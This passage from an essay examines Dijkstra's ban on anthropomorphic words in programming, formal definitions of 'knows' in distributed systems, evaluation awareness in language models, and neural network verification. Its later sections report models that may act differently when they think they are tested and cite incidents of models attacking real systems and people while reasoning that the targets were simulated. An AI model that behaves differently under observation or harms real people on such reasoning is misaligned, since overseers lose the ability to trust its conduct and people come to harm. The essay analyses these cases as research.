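Hamming, who was scathing about most of the talk, also agreed that people should "suppress all anthropomorphic words", because he thought they mislead beginners. He and Parnas both supported Dijkstra's rule, but neither said that the words make people reason step by step, which was Dijkstra's main argument for it.

William Scherlis, of Carnegie Mellon University, was known for advocating the mathematical methods that Dijkstra wanted to teach, but he was "troubled" by the idea that programmers should avoid certain ways of thinking. He argued that a good problem solver has many ways of attacking a problem and the maturity to choose among them, and that an informal sense of what a program does when it runs is one of those ways. He accepted the lesson of the dominoes and mentioned that teachers of artificial intelligence use the same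 puzzle to make the same point. In his view, programmers may use whatever means they like, as long as the finished program comes with a sound record of why it works.

Scherlis also found a weakness in Dijkstra's plan to teach first-year students an imperative language, one whose programs consist of commands such as "add one to *q*". If people should avoid thinking about what happens during a run, Scherlis asked, why teach them a language made of commands? The talk contains an answer. Dijkstra wanted to define each command by a rule for proving things about it, so that students would never need to picture a machine obeying it. He even proposed that the university should have no computer able to run the language, so that students would not be tempted to test their programs. Scherlis's question is still a good one, because a command naturally suggests that something happens, even if nobody says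 that the program "wants" it. If so, giving up mental words would not stop programmers from reasoning step by step.

Terry Winograd, of Stanford University, defended step-by-step reasoning. He asked what a drawing program should do if the user drags the cursor out of the window while drawing a rectangle. Designers can't answer this without imagining somebody using the program, so Winograd concluded that "we must train people to think well in operational terms". In his closing reply, Dijkstra discussed specifications and the future of mathematics, but he did not return to mental words or answer Scherlis's objection to banning ways of thinking.

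### Experts who use mental words

Most hackers (in the old sense of skilled and enthusiastic programmers) freely describe programs in terms of wants and desires, according to the Jargon File, a long-running dictionary of programmers' slang. Wheeler (2013) quotes this observation in *Don't anthropomorphize computers, they hate that*. These hackers are among the people who know best how programs work, so we would expect them to avoid mental words if such words prevented good reasoning. The dictionary suggests several reasons for the habit, including humility about complex systems that nobody fully understands, but Wheeler prefers the simpler explanation that human languages developed for talking about people. "The program got confused" takes four words, whereas his literal version, about a program that executed a different path from the one its programmer expected, takes fourteen. He accepts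 that such language confuses some people, but thinks the solution is to teach them that computers mindlessly follow instructions.

Programmers who used the language Smalltalk made a convention of describing the parts of a program, called objects, in the first person. Pratt (2002) gives the made-up example "I am a FooBar, and I like to foo around with bars" in *Obituary for Ole-Johan Dahl and Edsger Wybe Dijkstra*, a message sent to a Smalltalk mailing list two days after Dijkstra's death. Pratt adds that Dijkstra wanted to fine professors five dollars for this sort of thing, which Pratt calls "strange".

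In *Metaphors We Program By* (2006), the Cambridge researcher Alan Blackwell searched the official documentation of the Java programming language for metaphors and sorted them into types. Some metaphors describe parts of programs as having beliefs and intentions, or as belonging to a society with its own laws. Others describe programs as operating in historical time. So expert writers do use mental words alongside the picture of events in time that worried Dijkstra. But documentation has to explain what a program does when it runs, so we would expect it to mention time anyway. The study recorded how people write and did not measure how well they reason or how many errors they make.

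### Beginners and the hidden mind

The best-known study of beginners, Pea's *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming* (1986), found mistakes that learners from primary school to college make whatever programming language they use. Pea sorted these into three classes. In "parallelism" bugs, the learner supposes that several lines of a program are active at once. In "intentionality" bugs, the learner credits the program with goals or foresight. In "egocentrism" bugs, the learner assumes that the program contains things they meant but did not write. For example, someone might leave out the first line of the division program, assuming the computer will know to start counting from zero. Pea suggested that all three come from one "superbug", the idea that a hidden mind in the programming language can work out what the programmer intended.

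This is evidence that thinking of a machine as a person can be harmful. But the harm is almost the reverse of the one Dijkstra described, which was that programmers follow the run too closely. Pea's beginners trusted the machine to understand them and so failed to work out what it would do. Operational reasoning would fix these mistakes. A learner who went through the division program line by line would soon find that *q* had no starting value.

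The study also concerns a belief about machines, and people can use mental words without holding that belief, as the experts in the Jargon File do. Pea did not have some learners use mental words and others avoid them, so we can't tell whether the words encouraged the belief or whether learners would have held it anyway.

Saeed Dehnadi and Richard Bornat, two British researchers, reached a related conclusion by testing students at the start of a programming course. In Wheeler's summary, some students applied the same rule to every question, even if the rule was wrong. Others changed their approach from question to question, looking for a meaning that wasn't there, and a third group declined to answer. The consistent students were more likely to learn to program. A 2008 follow-up seemed to contradict this, but a 2009 combined analysis of six repetitions of an improved test confirmed it. In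 2014 Bornat withdrew the more extravagant claims of the original 2006 paper but still believed that Dehnadi had found something important. The tests measured whether students can treat a machine as a mindless follower of rules, not whether they say that programs want things.

Dijkstra advised keeping beginners away from program runs. After watching a demonstration of teaching software that showed on screen what a student's program was doing, he predicted "permanent mental damage" for most of the students who used it. In support of his approach, he said that hundreds of freshmen a year had successfully taken a course like the one he proposed, but he gave no results or comparison with other courses. Later research on teaching supported the opposite approach. In a thesis that reviews this research and has a heading "Programmers need to trace programs", Sorva (2012) argues that beginners have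 to master a "notional machine", a simplified picture of how the computer carries out a program.

### Teachers who encourage identification

Two well-known teaching methods ask learners to do what Dijkstra warned against. In *Mindstorms* (1980), the mathematician and educator Seymour Papert described children who learn geometry by steering a "turtle", a small robot or a shape on a screen, with commands to go forward and turn. When children are stuck, the teacher tells them to play turtle and walk the path themselves. Papert argued that children already know a lot about moving their own bodies, and that identifying with the turtle lets them use this knowledge.

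Playing turtle is operational, since the child acts out one run, but Papert used it to reach a general result. A child who wants an equilateral triangle often tells the turtle to turn 60 degrees at each corner, because that is the angle inside the triangle, and gets the wrong shape. Walking the path shows the child that the turtle has to turn further. When the turtle has gone all the way round and faces its original direction, it has turned 360 degrees, so it must turn 120 at each of the three corners. The total is the same for a trip around the edge of any figure. Like the invariant of the division program, it holds for every case, and children find it by identifying with a machine.

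*A Laboratory for Teaching Object-Oriented Thinking* (1989), by the American programmers Kent Beck and Ward Cunningham, describes a teaching method for older learners. Learners write an index card for each object in a program, listing its name, its "responsibilities" and the other objects it works with. Dijkstra had complained in 1985 about colleagues who gave components "responsibilities". The learners then act out particular situations, each holding up the card of the object they are playing. Beck and Cunningham noticed how strongly people identified with the objects whose cards they held. Their method supports the link that Dijkstra asserted, because learners identify with an object while stepping through a run. But Beck and Cunningham considered this an advantage, and they described their experience without measuring whether the resulting programs had more or fewer errors.

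An experiment could test Dijkstra's claim fairly directly. Researchers would give two groups of programmers the same program, described in mental words to one group and in neutral words to the other, and ask both whether it always works. They would then count the mistakes in each group, as well as how many people followed particular runs and how many looked for an invariant. There is enough research on how programmers picture programs to suggest methods. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a systematic review, lists work from the 1970s onward, including brain imaging of experts as they read code. But none of the studies described here compared the two vocabularies, so they don't show whether mental words cause errors.

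Programmers now also use mental words for tools that write programs for them. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023) reports on beginning students who worked for 30 minutes with Copilot, an assistant based on a language model that suggests the next lines of a program as the user types. Several felt that it was aware and knowledgeable. One said that it had read their mind, and another asked whether it knew what they were trying to do. The researchers observed and interviewed the students and sorted their remarks by theme, but did not examine whether those who spoke this way accepted more wrong suggestions.

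Like Pea's beginners, these students felt that something in the machine understood their intentions. In 1986 that was a mistake, because an ordinary programming language does nothing about what its user meant but didn't write. But a language model often completes a half-written program in the way its user intended. The students' remarks also fit badly with Dijkstra's argument that mental words make people imagine a program's steps. Someone who says that Copilot "knows what I want" is usually predicting what it will suggest next, not picturing the billions of multiplications that produce the suggestion.

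## An exact definition of "the process knows"

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gave "knows" a meaning as definite as the one "wants" had in Dijkstra's 1971 proof. The paper first appeared in 1984, a year before Dijkstra's talk to the philosophers. It starts from something network designers often say, that once the sender of a packet receives an acknowledgement, it "knows" the packet has arrived, so it can discard its copy and send the next one. Halpern and Moses found it ironic that formal proofs avoided mentioning knowledge when the informal arguments behind them relied on it.

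The definition applies to a protocol, the rules by which several processes exchange messages, and to the set of all runs that the protocol allows. A point is one moment in one run. At every point each process has some internal state, which includes whatever messages it has stored. A process knows a fact at a point if the fact holds at every point, in any allowed run, where the process has that same state. In symbols, process *i* knows *φ* at time *t* in run *r* if and only if

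*φ* holds at every (*r′*, *t′*) where *i* has the same state as at (*r*, *t*).

A process can know only true things, because the point it is actually at is one of those compared. Halpern and Moses also allow us to compare something other than the internal state, such as a process's complete history, meaning everything it has sent and received so far. A process never forgets if we compare complete histories, but it can forget if we compare states, because two different pasts may lead to the same state.

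### One bit over an unreliable channel

Suppose a sender has one bit, 0 or 1, and transmits it once to a receiver. If the bit arrives, the receiver sends back one acknowledgement. The channel may lose either message, but it never changes a message or delivers one that was not sent. For each value of the bit there are three possible runs: the bit gets lost (A), the bit arrives but the acknowledgement gets lost (B), or both arrive (C). The table shows how the three runs end when the bit is 1.

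| Run | Receiver has received | Sender has received | Receiver knows the bit | Sender knows that the receiver knows | Receiver knows that the sender knows that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | nothing | no | no | no |
| B | a 1 | nothing | yes | no | no |
| C | a 1 | the acknowledgement | yes | yes | no |

In run A the receiver has received nothing, and its state would be the same if the bit were 0 and had been lost, so it doesn't know the bit. In B and C it has received a 1, which never happens when the bit is 0, so it knows the bit. The sender's state is the same in A and B, because in both it has sent a 1 and received nothing, so in B it doesn't know that the receiver knows the bit. In C the sender has received the acknowledgement, so it does know this. The receiver's state is the same in B and C, so in neither run does it know whether the acknowledgement arrived.

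A third message acknowledging the acknowledgement would change the last "no" in run C to "yes", but its sender wouldn't know whether it had arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge.

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In Halpern and Moses's test, two points are linked if some member of the group has the same state at both, and a fact is common knowledge at a point only if it holds at every point that a chain of links can reach. In the example, the receiver links C to B, the sender links B to A, and the receiver links A to the run in which the bit is 0 and gets lost. So even in run C, where every message arrives, it isn't common knowledge that the bit is 1. More acknowledgements don't change this, because they only make the chain longer.

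Their general theorem is that, if messages can always fail to arrive, the only facts that become common knowledge are those that would have become so without any messages. For example, if all the processes can read one shared clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

### Two generals

The theorem settles an older puzzle, which Halpern and Moses credit to Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may be captured on the way. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The puzzle is how long they need to agree on an attack if the messenger gets through every time that night.

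The generals can never agree to attack. Suppose some protocol ensured that neither division ever attacked alone, and consider any point where both generals attack. General A follows fixed rules, so A attacks at every point where A has the same information. Under this protocol B also attacks at all of those points, so A knows that both are attacking. The same is true of B. So whenever both attack, both know it, and since this holds at every such point, both know that both know it, and so on. An attack therefore requires common knowledge of the attack. Without any messages there would be no attack and so no such common knowledge, and by the theorem messages can't create it. So under any protocol that never sends one division in alone, nobody ever attacks.

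Other joint tasks need only a few levels. Halpern and Moses discuss a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. If Alice and Bob are the only muddy ones, each of them knows that at least one child is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, because she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. When their father announces that at least one child is muddy, he tells them something they already knew, but he adds the missing level, because Alice now knows that Bob knows it. He then asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy, and Bob says no. Alice can conclude that Bob saw mud on her, and the next time their father asks, both can answer yes.

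Halpern and Moses show that practical networks never attain common knowledge under the strict definition. They propose weaker versions that networks can attain, such as everyone learning a fact within a fixed time. *Common Knowledge, Regained (2023)* offers a different definition for settings where the traditional kind does not arise.

### Programs that test for knowledge

Halpern and Moses later wrote the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi. It describes programs whose instructions test for knowledge. The sender's program might be "if you do not know that the receiver knows the bit, send it". No computer can execute this line directly, so a programmer has to replace the test with one on the sender's state. If the channel can lose messages, the test becomes "if no acknowledgement has arrived". If the channel always delivers at once, it becomes "if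 you have not yet sent the bit". The original line, which uses the word "know", covers both programs and explains why they differ.

However, what a process knows depends on which runs are possible, which depends on what the program does. When the program tests what the process knows, this dependence is circular, so some such programs correspond to several ordinary programs and others to none.

The original paper won the 1997 Gödel Prize. ACM SIGACT's *1997 Gödel Prize* observes that researchers "naturally think (and speak)" of agents knowing things, and credits Halpern and Moses with making this informal notion rigorous. EATCS's *Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* lists the same paper as a 2009 winner of the prize named after Dijkstra, who had wanted to fine people for talking that way. He had died seven years earlier, so the award is no evidence that he would have approved.

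### What Dijkstra could still object to

The paper is good evidence against Dijkstra's main argument, that mental words tie people to operational reasoning. The definition does refer to runs, but to all of them at once, and the proof about the generals doesn't follow any run from beginning to end. Before Halpern and Moses, Yemini and Cohen had proved the same result without using the word "knows". They complained that such proofs were cumbersome and that the field lacked proper tools, which the mental word later helped to supply.

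Dijkstra could have answered that the proofs work without the word "knows". If we replace "the receiver knows the bit" with "the receiver's state determines the bit" throughout, every step remains valid. But designers already said "knows", and their habit led Halpern and Moses to the definition. The word also makes the levels of knowledge easier to talk about. "The sender's state determines that the receiver's state determines the bit" is exact, but a third level would make it hard to read.

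His complaint about connotations is harder to dismiss, because the ordinary meaning of "know" can mislead even though the exact definition brings in nothing human. As Halpern and Moses point out, a process can know a fact without being "aware" of it and without computing anything. Even a process that is always in the same state knows every fact that holds at all points. A process also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Suppose it stores a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Those primes are the same at every point where it stores that number, so by the definition it knows them, although it may have no practical way of finding them. Anyone who hears that it "knows the factors" will expect it to be able to produce them.

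Halpern and Moses acknowledge this gap, writing that there is no unique "correct" answer to what it means for a processor to know something, and that some applications need a definition that takes account of what the processor can compute. Their answer to Dijkstra therefore applies only to people who can state which fact they mean, which states they are comparing and which runs are possible. Most programmers who say that a program knows something have not worked this out. The paper also does not cover "wants" or "tries".

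### "The model knows it is being tested"

People who test language models often ask whether a model knows that it is being tested, because a model that can tell might behave well only during tests. When the definition is applied to this question, the fact to be known is that the conversation is a test. The model's state depends only on its weights and the text so far, and the possible runs are all the conversations it could have, with testers or ordinary users. The model therefore knows that it is being tested only if no ordinary user could produce the same text. But users can type anything that testers can, so under the strict definition no model ever knows that it is being tested, however perceptive it seems.

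The definition is useful for networks because a protocol limits the possible runs. Nobody has specified which conversations a language model can have, but we can still ask the weaker question of how well the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) described the British government institute's tests of models before their release. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of the episodes in one test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, though considering a possibility is not the same as believing it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering, that evaluators were reading that text.

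Even if Mythos 5.2 had stated flatly in 96% of episodes that it was in a test, this would not show that it could recognize one. A model that wrote "this is a test" at the start of every conversation would score 100%. We also need to know how often the model says so when nobody is testing it. Let *h* be the share of tests in which it says so, *f* the share of ordinary conversations in which it says so, and *p* the share of all conversations that are tests. When the model says that it is in a test, the probability that it is right is

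*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If *h* and *f* are both 96%, this comes to *p*, so the remark is no evidence either way. If *f* is instead 5%, and one conversation in a hundred is a test, the remark is evidence of a test, but it is still right only about 16% of the time.

*f* is hard to measure. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment (2026)* reports an experiment in which models received standing instructions stating that they were in real use. Their answers still indicated an evaluation between 15% and 55% of the time, and the style of the prompts influenced the answer. These answers were correct, because the models were in an experiment, so they don't count as false alarms. The result shows that models' answers don't simply follow their instructions. To measure false alarms, researchers need conversations from real use.

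*EvalDetectBench (2026)* uses such conversations. It contains 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, which a model has to classify as one or the other. The evaluations consist of 315 chats and 98 sessions in which a model carries out a task such as coding. The real use consists of 188 chats and 145 such sessions. This mixture makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model that labeled every chat an evaluation and every task session real use would be right in 460 of the 746 cases, or 62%, without using any feature specific to evaluations.

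Models also make the opposite mistake and take real things for part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models were being tested, as they had been told, but the systems they reached were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a similar incident at the British institute, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It often attacked even in situations where, if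 asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In those cases the state behind its answer, whatever we call it, did not guide what the model did.

### Criteria for belief

Since a belief can be false, "believes" may suit such cases better than "knows", but then we need a way to tell when a model has a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for beliefs inside the network rather than in its output. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that reads some of the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and uses them to predict whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief, and the model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

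- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right about plain facts that the model ought to have learned.
- Coherence: they fit together, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite readings and a paraphrase gets the same one.
- Uniformity: one way of reading the numbers works for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on what the probe reads when it produces its output, so that altering those numbers alters its answers in the expected way.

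None of these is enough alone. One probe did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probe had found something that matched truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. Coherence is also too weak, because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as consistent as "this is true". Use is hard to check because nobody has a good overall account of how a language model turns its beliefs, if it has any, into text.

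In the evidence about tests, the 96% figure is relevant to none of these standards, because it only counts what the model wrote. Some of Anthropic's measurements are relevant to use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an audit in which investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, they found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped an actual choice. For Opus 5.5, another Claude model, the figure was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Because these transcripts come from an audit, they also can't show how often the same signs appear when a model is talking to a real user.

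Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder tried to do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They start from the view, which the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman summarized in 2025, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. The computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended ascribing beliefs because it is useful decades earlier. To turn the view into a numerical test, Smolin and Wilder represent a belief as one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of confidence that something is true, and check whether that number can predict many different answers.

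One of their subjects is kidney disease. The model reads a description of a patient and answers 16 questions, each asked separately. Some ask how likely the patient is to have the disease. Others ask for a decision, such as whether to order a test, under various rules. For each yes-or-no decision, they assume that

log-odds of "yes" = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *q* is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and *α* and *β* are fixed for each question, with *β* above zero. So a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters, because with complicated enough formulas a single number could encode any behaviour at all. They work out *z* for a new patient from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. They did the same with Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and with forecasts of social science experiments, using 500 cases for each subject.

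The method works well for the most capable models. In Smolin and Wilder's comparisons, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. The results were much worse for weaker models, partly because the wording of a question affected their decisions. "Say yes if the probability is above one third" and "take a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not" call for the same decision, but weaker models often had a higher threshold for betting than for saying yes. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

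The success is evidence that "believes" can be more than a loose metaphor for these models. This claim is weaker than those Halpern and Moses proved, because a good statistical fit, unlike a theorem, allows exceptions. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They didn't study whether models believe that they are in a test, but their method would suit the question. Researchers could ask a model about the same conversation in 16 ways, including decisions that depend on whether the user is real, and see whether a single number predicts the answers. It would probably predict them badly in the reconstructions that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, where Mythos 5 often said one thing and did another.

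Another problem is identifying what has the belief. In a protocol the processes are separate from the start, so it is clear which of them knows the bit. With a language model, the belief could belong to the weights, which all conversations share, or to the model in one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two copies of a model with the same weights and task can therefore reach different beliefs, and "the model believes it is being tested" may be true of only one of them.

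## Reasoning about a trained network without running it

Dijkstra's alternative to operational reasoning needs a program text to reason from, a specification for the program to meet, and a proof that the program meets it. Anyone who uses his objection against saying that a language model "knows" or "wants" something has to show that this alternative is available for a trained network. Otherwise people would give up the mental words without gaining another way to reason about the network.

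### A short program and 175 billion numbers

A trained network does have a program text, and the part that people wrote is short. *Transformers for software engineers*, written by a programmer from Anthropic and published on Made of Bugs, contains almost all of a language model in a few pages of code. The model is a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, with the dimensions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

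For each piece of the input text, the program keeps a list of 12,288 numbers. It passes these lists through 96 layers, each of which uses them to compute changes and adds those changes to the lists. One half of a layer, called attention, moves information between positions in the text. The other half consists of 49,152 neurons, which handle each position separately. A neuron multiplies each number in the list by its own weight and adds up the products. It then applies a simple fixed function to the sum, multiplies a second set of 12,288 weights by the result, and adds them to the list.

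A programmer can learn all this in an afternoon, but the code doesn't include the weights. A model with these dimensions has about 175 billion weights, with 12 × 12,288² in each of the 96 layers and about 1.2 billion more for turning text into numbers and back. Made of Bugs compares the layers to a machine's instructions and the weights to operands, the numbers those instructions work on. As with microgpt, almost everything that training achieves is in the weights.

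In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra wrote that mathematicians had ignored programming because programs were so much longer than the formulas they were used to that they didn't recognize them as formulas. His remedy was to divide a program into parts, and the parts into smaller parts, until each was small enough to reason about. In a written program, the programmer chooses the parts, decides what each one does, and names it. The 96 layers also divide a language model into parts, but nobody decided what each layer would do. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, are trying to identify and name what the parts do after training. The Anthropic programmer compares this to working out what a program does from its machine code alone.

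Dijkstra also held that the only reliable way to obtain a program is for people to derive it by manipulating symbols, and he concluded that "automatic programming" is a contradiction in terms. Training is automatic programming in a fairly literal sense, and it produces a working program without the derivation that would show why it works.

### The firewall

Several colleagues who replied to Dijkstra in 1989 thought that large systems have no proper specification even when people write every line. In Denning's collection, Karp quoted John Ousterhout, who was building an operating system called Sprite. Ousterhout called large programs "inherently unspecifiable", because nobody has a clear notion of how they should behave. His team had spent much of the previous two years correcting errors caused by their own mistaken view of how the system should behave. He expected Dijkstra to say that nobody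 should build a system before understanding exactly what it should do, but he thought such understanding was impossible in any new field of engineering.

Winograd, who had brought up the drawing program, complained that Dijkstra described the programmer's task as if someone else had already done the hard work of finding a suitable specification. M. H. van Emden, of the University of Victoria, liked Dijkstra's proposed course but thought that proofs would solve only the smaller part of the problem with software. He argued that people don't really know what they want from a complex system, and that one way to find out is to write a specification, derive a program from it, run the program and discover that they wanted something else. He would therefore teach students to run programs "to debug the specifications".

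Dijkstra answered that a specification is a "logical firewall" between two concerns. The "pleasantness problem" is whether a machine that meets the specification is the machine we want. The "correctness problem" is how to design a machine that meets it. He assigned the correctness problem to symbol manipulation and the pleasantness problem to psychology and experimentation. He admitted that the choice of a specification may be far from obvious, and claimed only that the effort to build such a firewall is worthwhile whenever it succeeds.

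This is a good answer to van Emden, because running a program to find out what we want is an experiment about pleasantness. But it also limits Dijkstra's rule against operational reasoning. Suppose a company wants its language model to give useful medical advice and to admit when it is unsure. Without an exact definition of a good answer, there is no correctness problem to solve by symbol manipulation. The company can still ask whether people would like to have such a machine, and by Dijkstra's own division it should answer that question with psychology and experiments. Most questions about language models are of this sort. Experimenting on a program means running it, so someone who studies a model by running it thousands of times is not neglecting a better method.

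The division does not by itself justify mental words. Dijkstra presumably meant the psychology of the machine's users, and researchers can report an experiment on a language model without saying what the model wants. He could also have given the answer Ousterhout predicted, that nobody should build a machine without an exact specification. That position is coherent, but it is an objection to language models, not to the words people use about them.

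Experiments also leave more doubt than proofs. Dijkstra repeated in 1988 that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence. Parnas replied that well-designed statistical tests can at least estimate the probability of a failure, and recent proposals to bound the probability of bad outputs start from the same idea. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a bad answer, its rate of bad answers is probably below one in a thousand, because a model with that rate would get through 3,000 requests without a bad answer only about 5% of the time. But the estimate applies only to requests like those in the test, and people who want a bad answer do not choose their requests at random.

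As a compromise, Scherlis suggested proving "small theorems about large systems" and relying on informal methods for the rest. This is possible for trained networks too. We can't specify everything we want from a network that classifies photographs, but we can specify exactly that its answer should stay the same when no pixel changes by more than a given amount.

### Bounding every output at once

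A network with two inputs is enough to show how such a proof works. Let

*f* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

where ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose that *x*₁ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and *x*₂ anything from 0.4 to 0.6. There are infinitely many such inputs, so we can't test them all. But we can calculate with the ranges themselves.

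| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| *f* | 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 | 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4 |

ReLU makes no difference because both sums are always positive. So *f* lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and we have shown this without running the network on any input. If the specification is that *f* must be at least 0.5, the network meets it.

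The bounds are correct but loose. ReLU leaves both sums unchanged here, so *f* is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The table's range is wider because it combines the bounds on the two sums as if they were independent, although they share the same inputs. For *f* to equal 0.6, *x*₁ would have to be 0.9 in the first sum and 1.1 in the second. The network would therefore satisfy a specification that *f* must be at least 0.7, but the table would not prove it.

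We can fix this by splitting the range of *x*₁ and doing the calculation separately for 0.9 to 1.0 and 1.0 to 1.1. The lower bound is then 0.7 for each half, which is enough. With *n* equal slices it is 0.8 − 0.2/*n*. Alternatively, we can keep track of how both sums depend on the same inputs. We write *x*₁ as 1 + 0.1*a* and *x*₂ as 0.5 + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* lie between −1 and 1. The sums are then 1.5 + 0.1*a* + 0.1*b* and 0.5 + 0.1*a* − 0.1*b*. When we subtract, *a* cancels and leaves 1 + 0.2*b*, which gives the exact range.

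*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) presents the plain interval and the range with shared terms (called a zonotope) as part of abstract interpretation, an older technique for verifying properties of ordinary programs "without actually running" them. Like the proof for the division program, abstract interpretation works from what each step does, not from any particular run, so it is the kind of reasoning Dijkstra asked for.

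Verification gets harder when a sum can be either positive or negative. ReLU then keeps the positive values and turns the negative ones into 0, so no single formula covers them all. The verifier has to use a looser bound or handle the two cases separately. With 30 such neurons there can be 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. This is Dijkstra's problem of too many cases again, although each case now covers a region of inputs rather than a single run.

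### What the tools can prove

An annual competition tests such methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, which received 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines refined bounds with splitting into cases. It solved 3,164 problems, proving the specification in 1,982 and finding an input that violates it in 1,182.

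The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the winner solved all 18 problems involving it. The specifications required the classification to stay the same under changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. This is considerable progress. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, reported successes with networks of up to a million neurons and noted that most work in the field concerned this kind of stability for images. But Mistral's Large 4 has about 7,000 times as many weights as VGGNet16, and a proof about one photograph and slight variations of it doesn't apply to other photographs.

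Transformers are difficult to verify even when tiny, because attention involves more complicated functions than ReLU. One set of problems used image-classifying transformers with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. Its designers had removed the easiest problems and those with known violations. The competition's winning tool proved 123 of the remaining 200. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the organisers penalised it for ten answers elsewhere in the competition. Because the problems with known violations had been removed, this set offers little chance of catching a false proof.

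Verification comes closest to Dijkstra's ideal for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, and the designers could state exactly what the advice should be in certain situations. Three tools solved all 186 verification problems, proving that the required property held in 139 and finding a violation in 47. Some of these problems originally took days, and others never finished. Because the networks have a narrow job, a specification can separate what they should do from whether they do it, which is the firewall Dijkstra wanted.

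The problems nearest to language models concern a classifier with about 4,000 weights. One version detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, because European law requires chatbots to answer this truthfully. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives only 30 numbers per sentence. The designers took a sentence, produced variants with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box (in 30 dimensions) that contains the numbers for all of them. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner solved all 1,080 problems, proving that the classifier meets the specification in only 418 and finding a violation in the other 662.

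Neither result clearly shows what will happen for users. A violation may be at a point in the box that no sentence produces, and a variant that the designers didn't think of may lie outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. Whether two sentences have the same meaning is part of what Dijkstra called the pleasantness problem, and the box only replaces that question with a set of examples.

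Parnas had warned in 1989 that formal proofs often contain errors and that real computers may not satisfy the axioms. Ladner and colleagues had to deal with both problems. Many verification tools treat a network's numbers as exact, but a running network rounds them, so an input very close to the boundary can violate the specification on one machine and not on another. The organisers fixed one reference version of the software to settle such cases. They also penalised several tools for wrong answers, including the winner, which gave one. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its makers had Anthropic's Claude, a language model with no specification of its own, write it over two months. The organisers would eventually like every tool to supply its proofs, so that nobody has to rely on the tool or on whoever wrote it.

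### Short proofs require understanding

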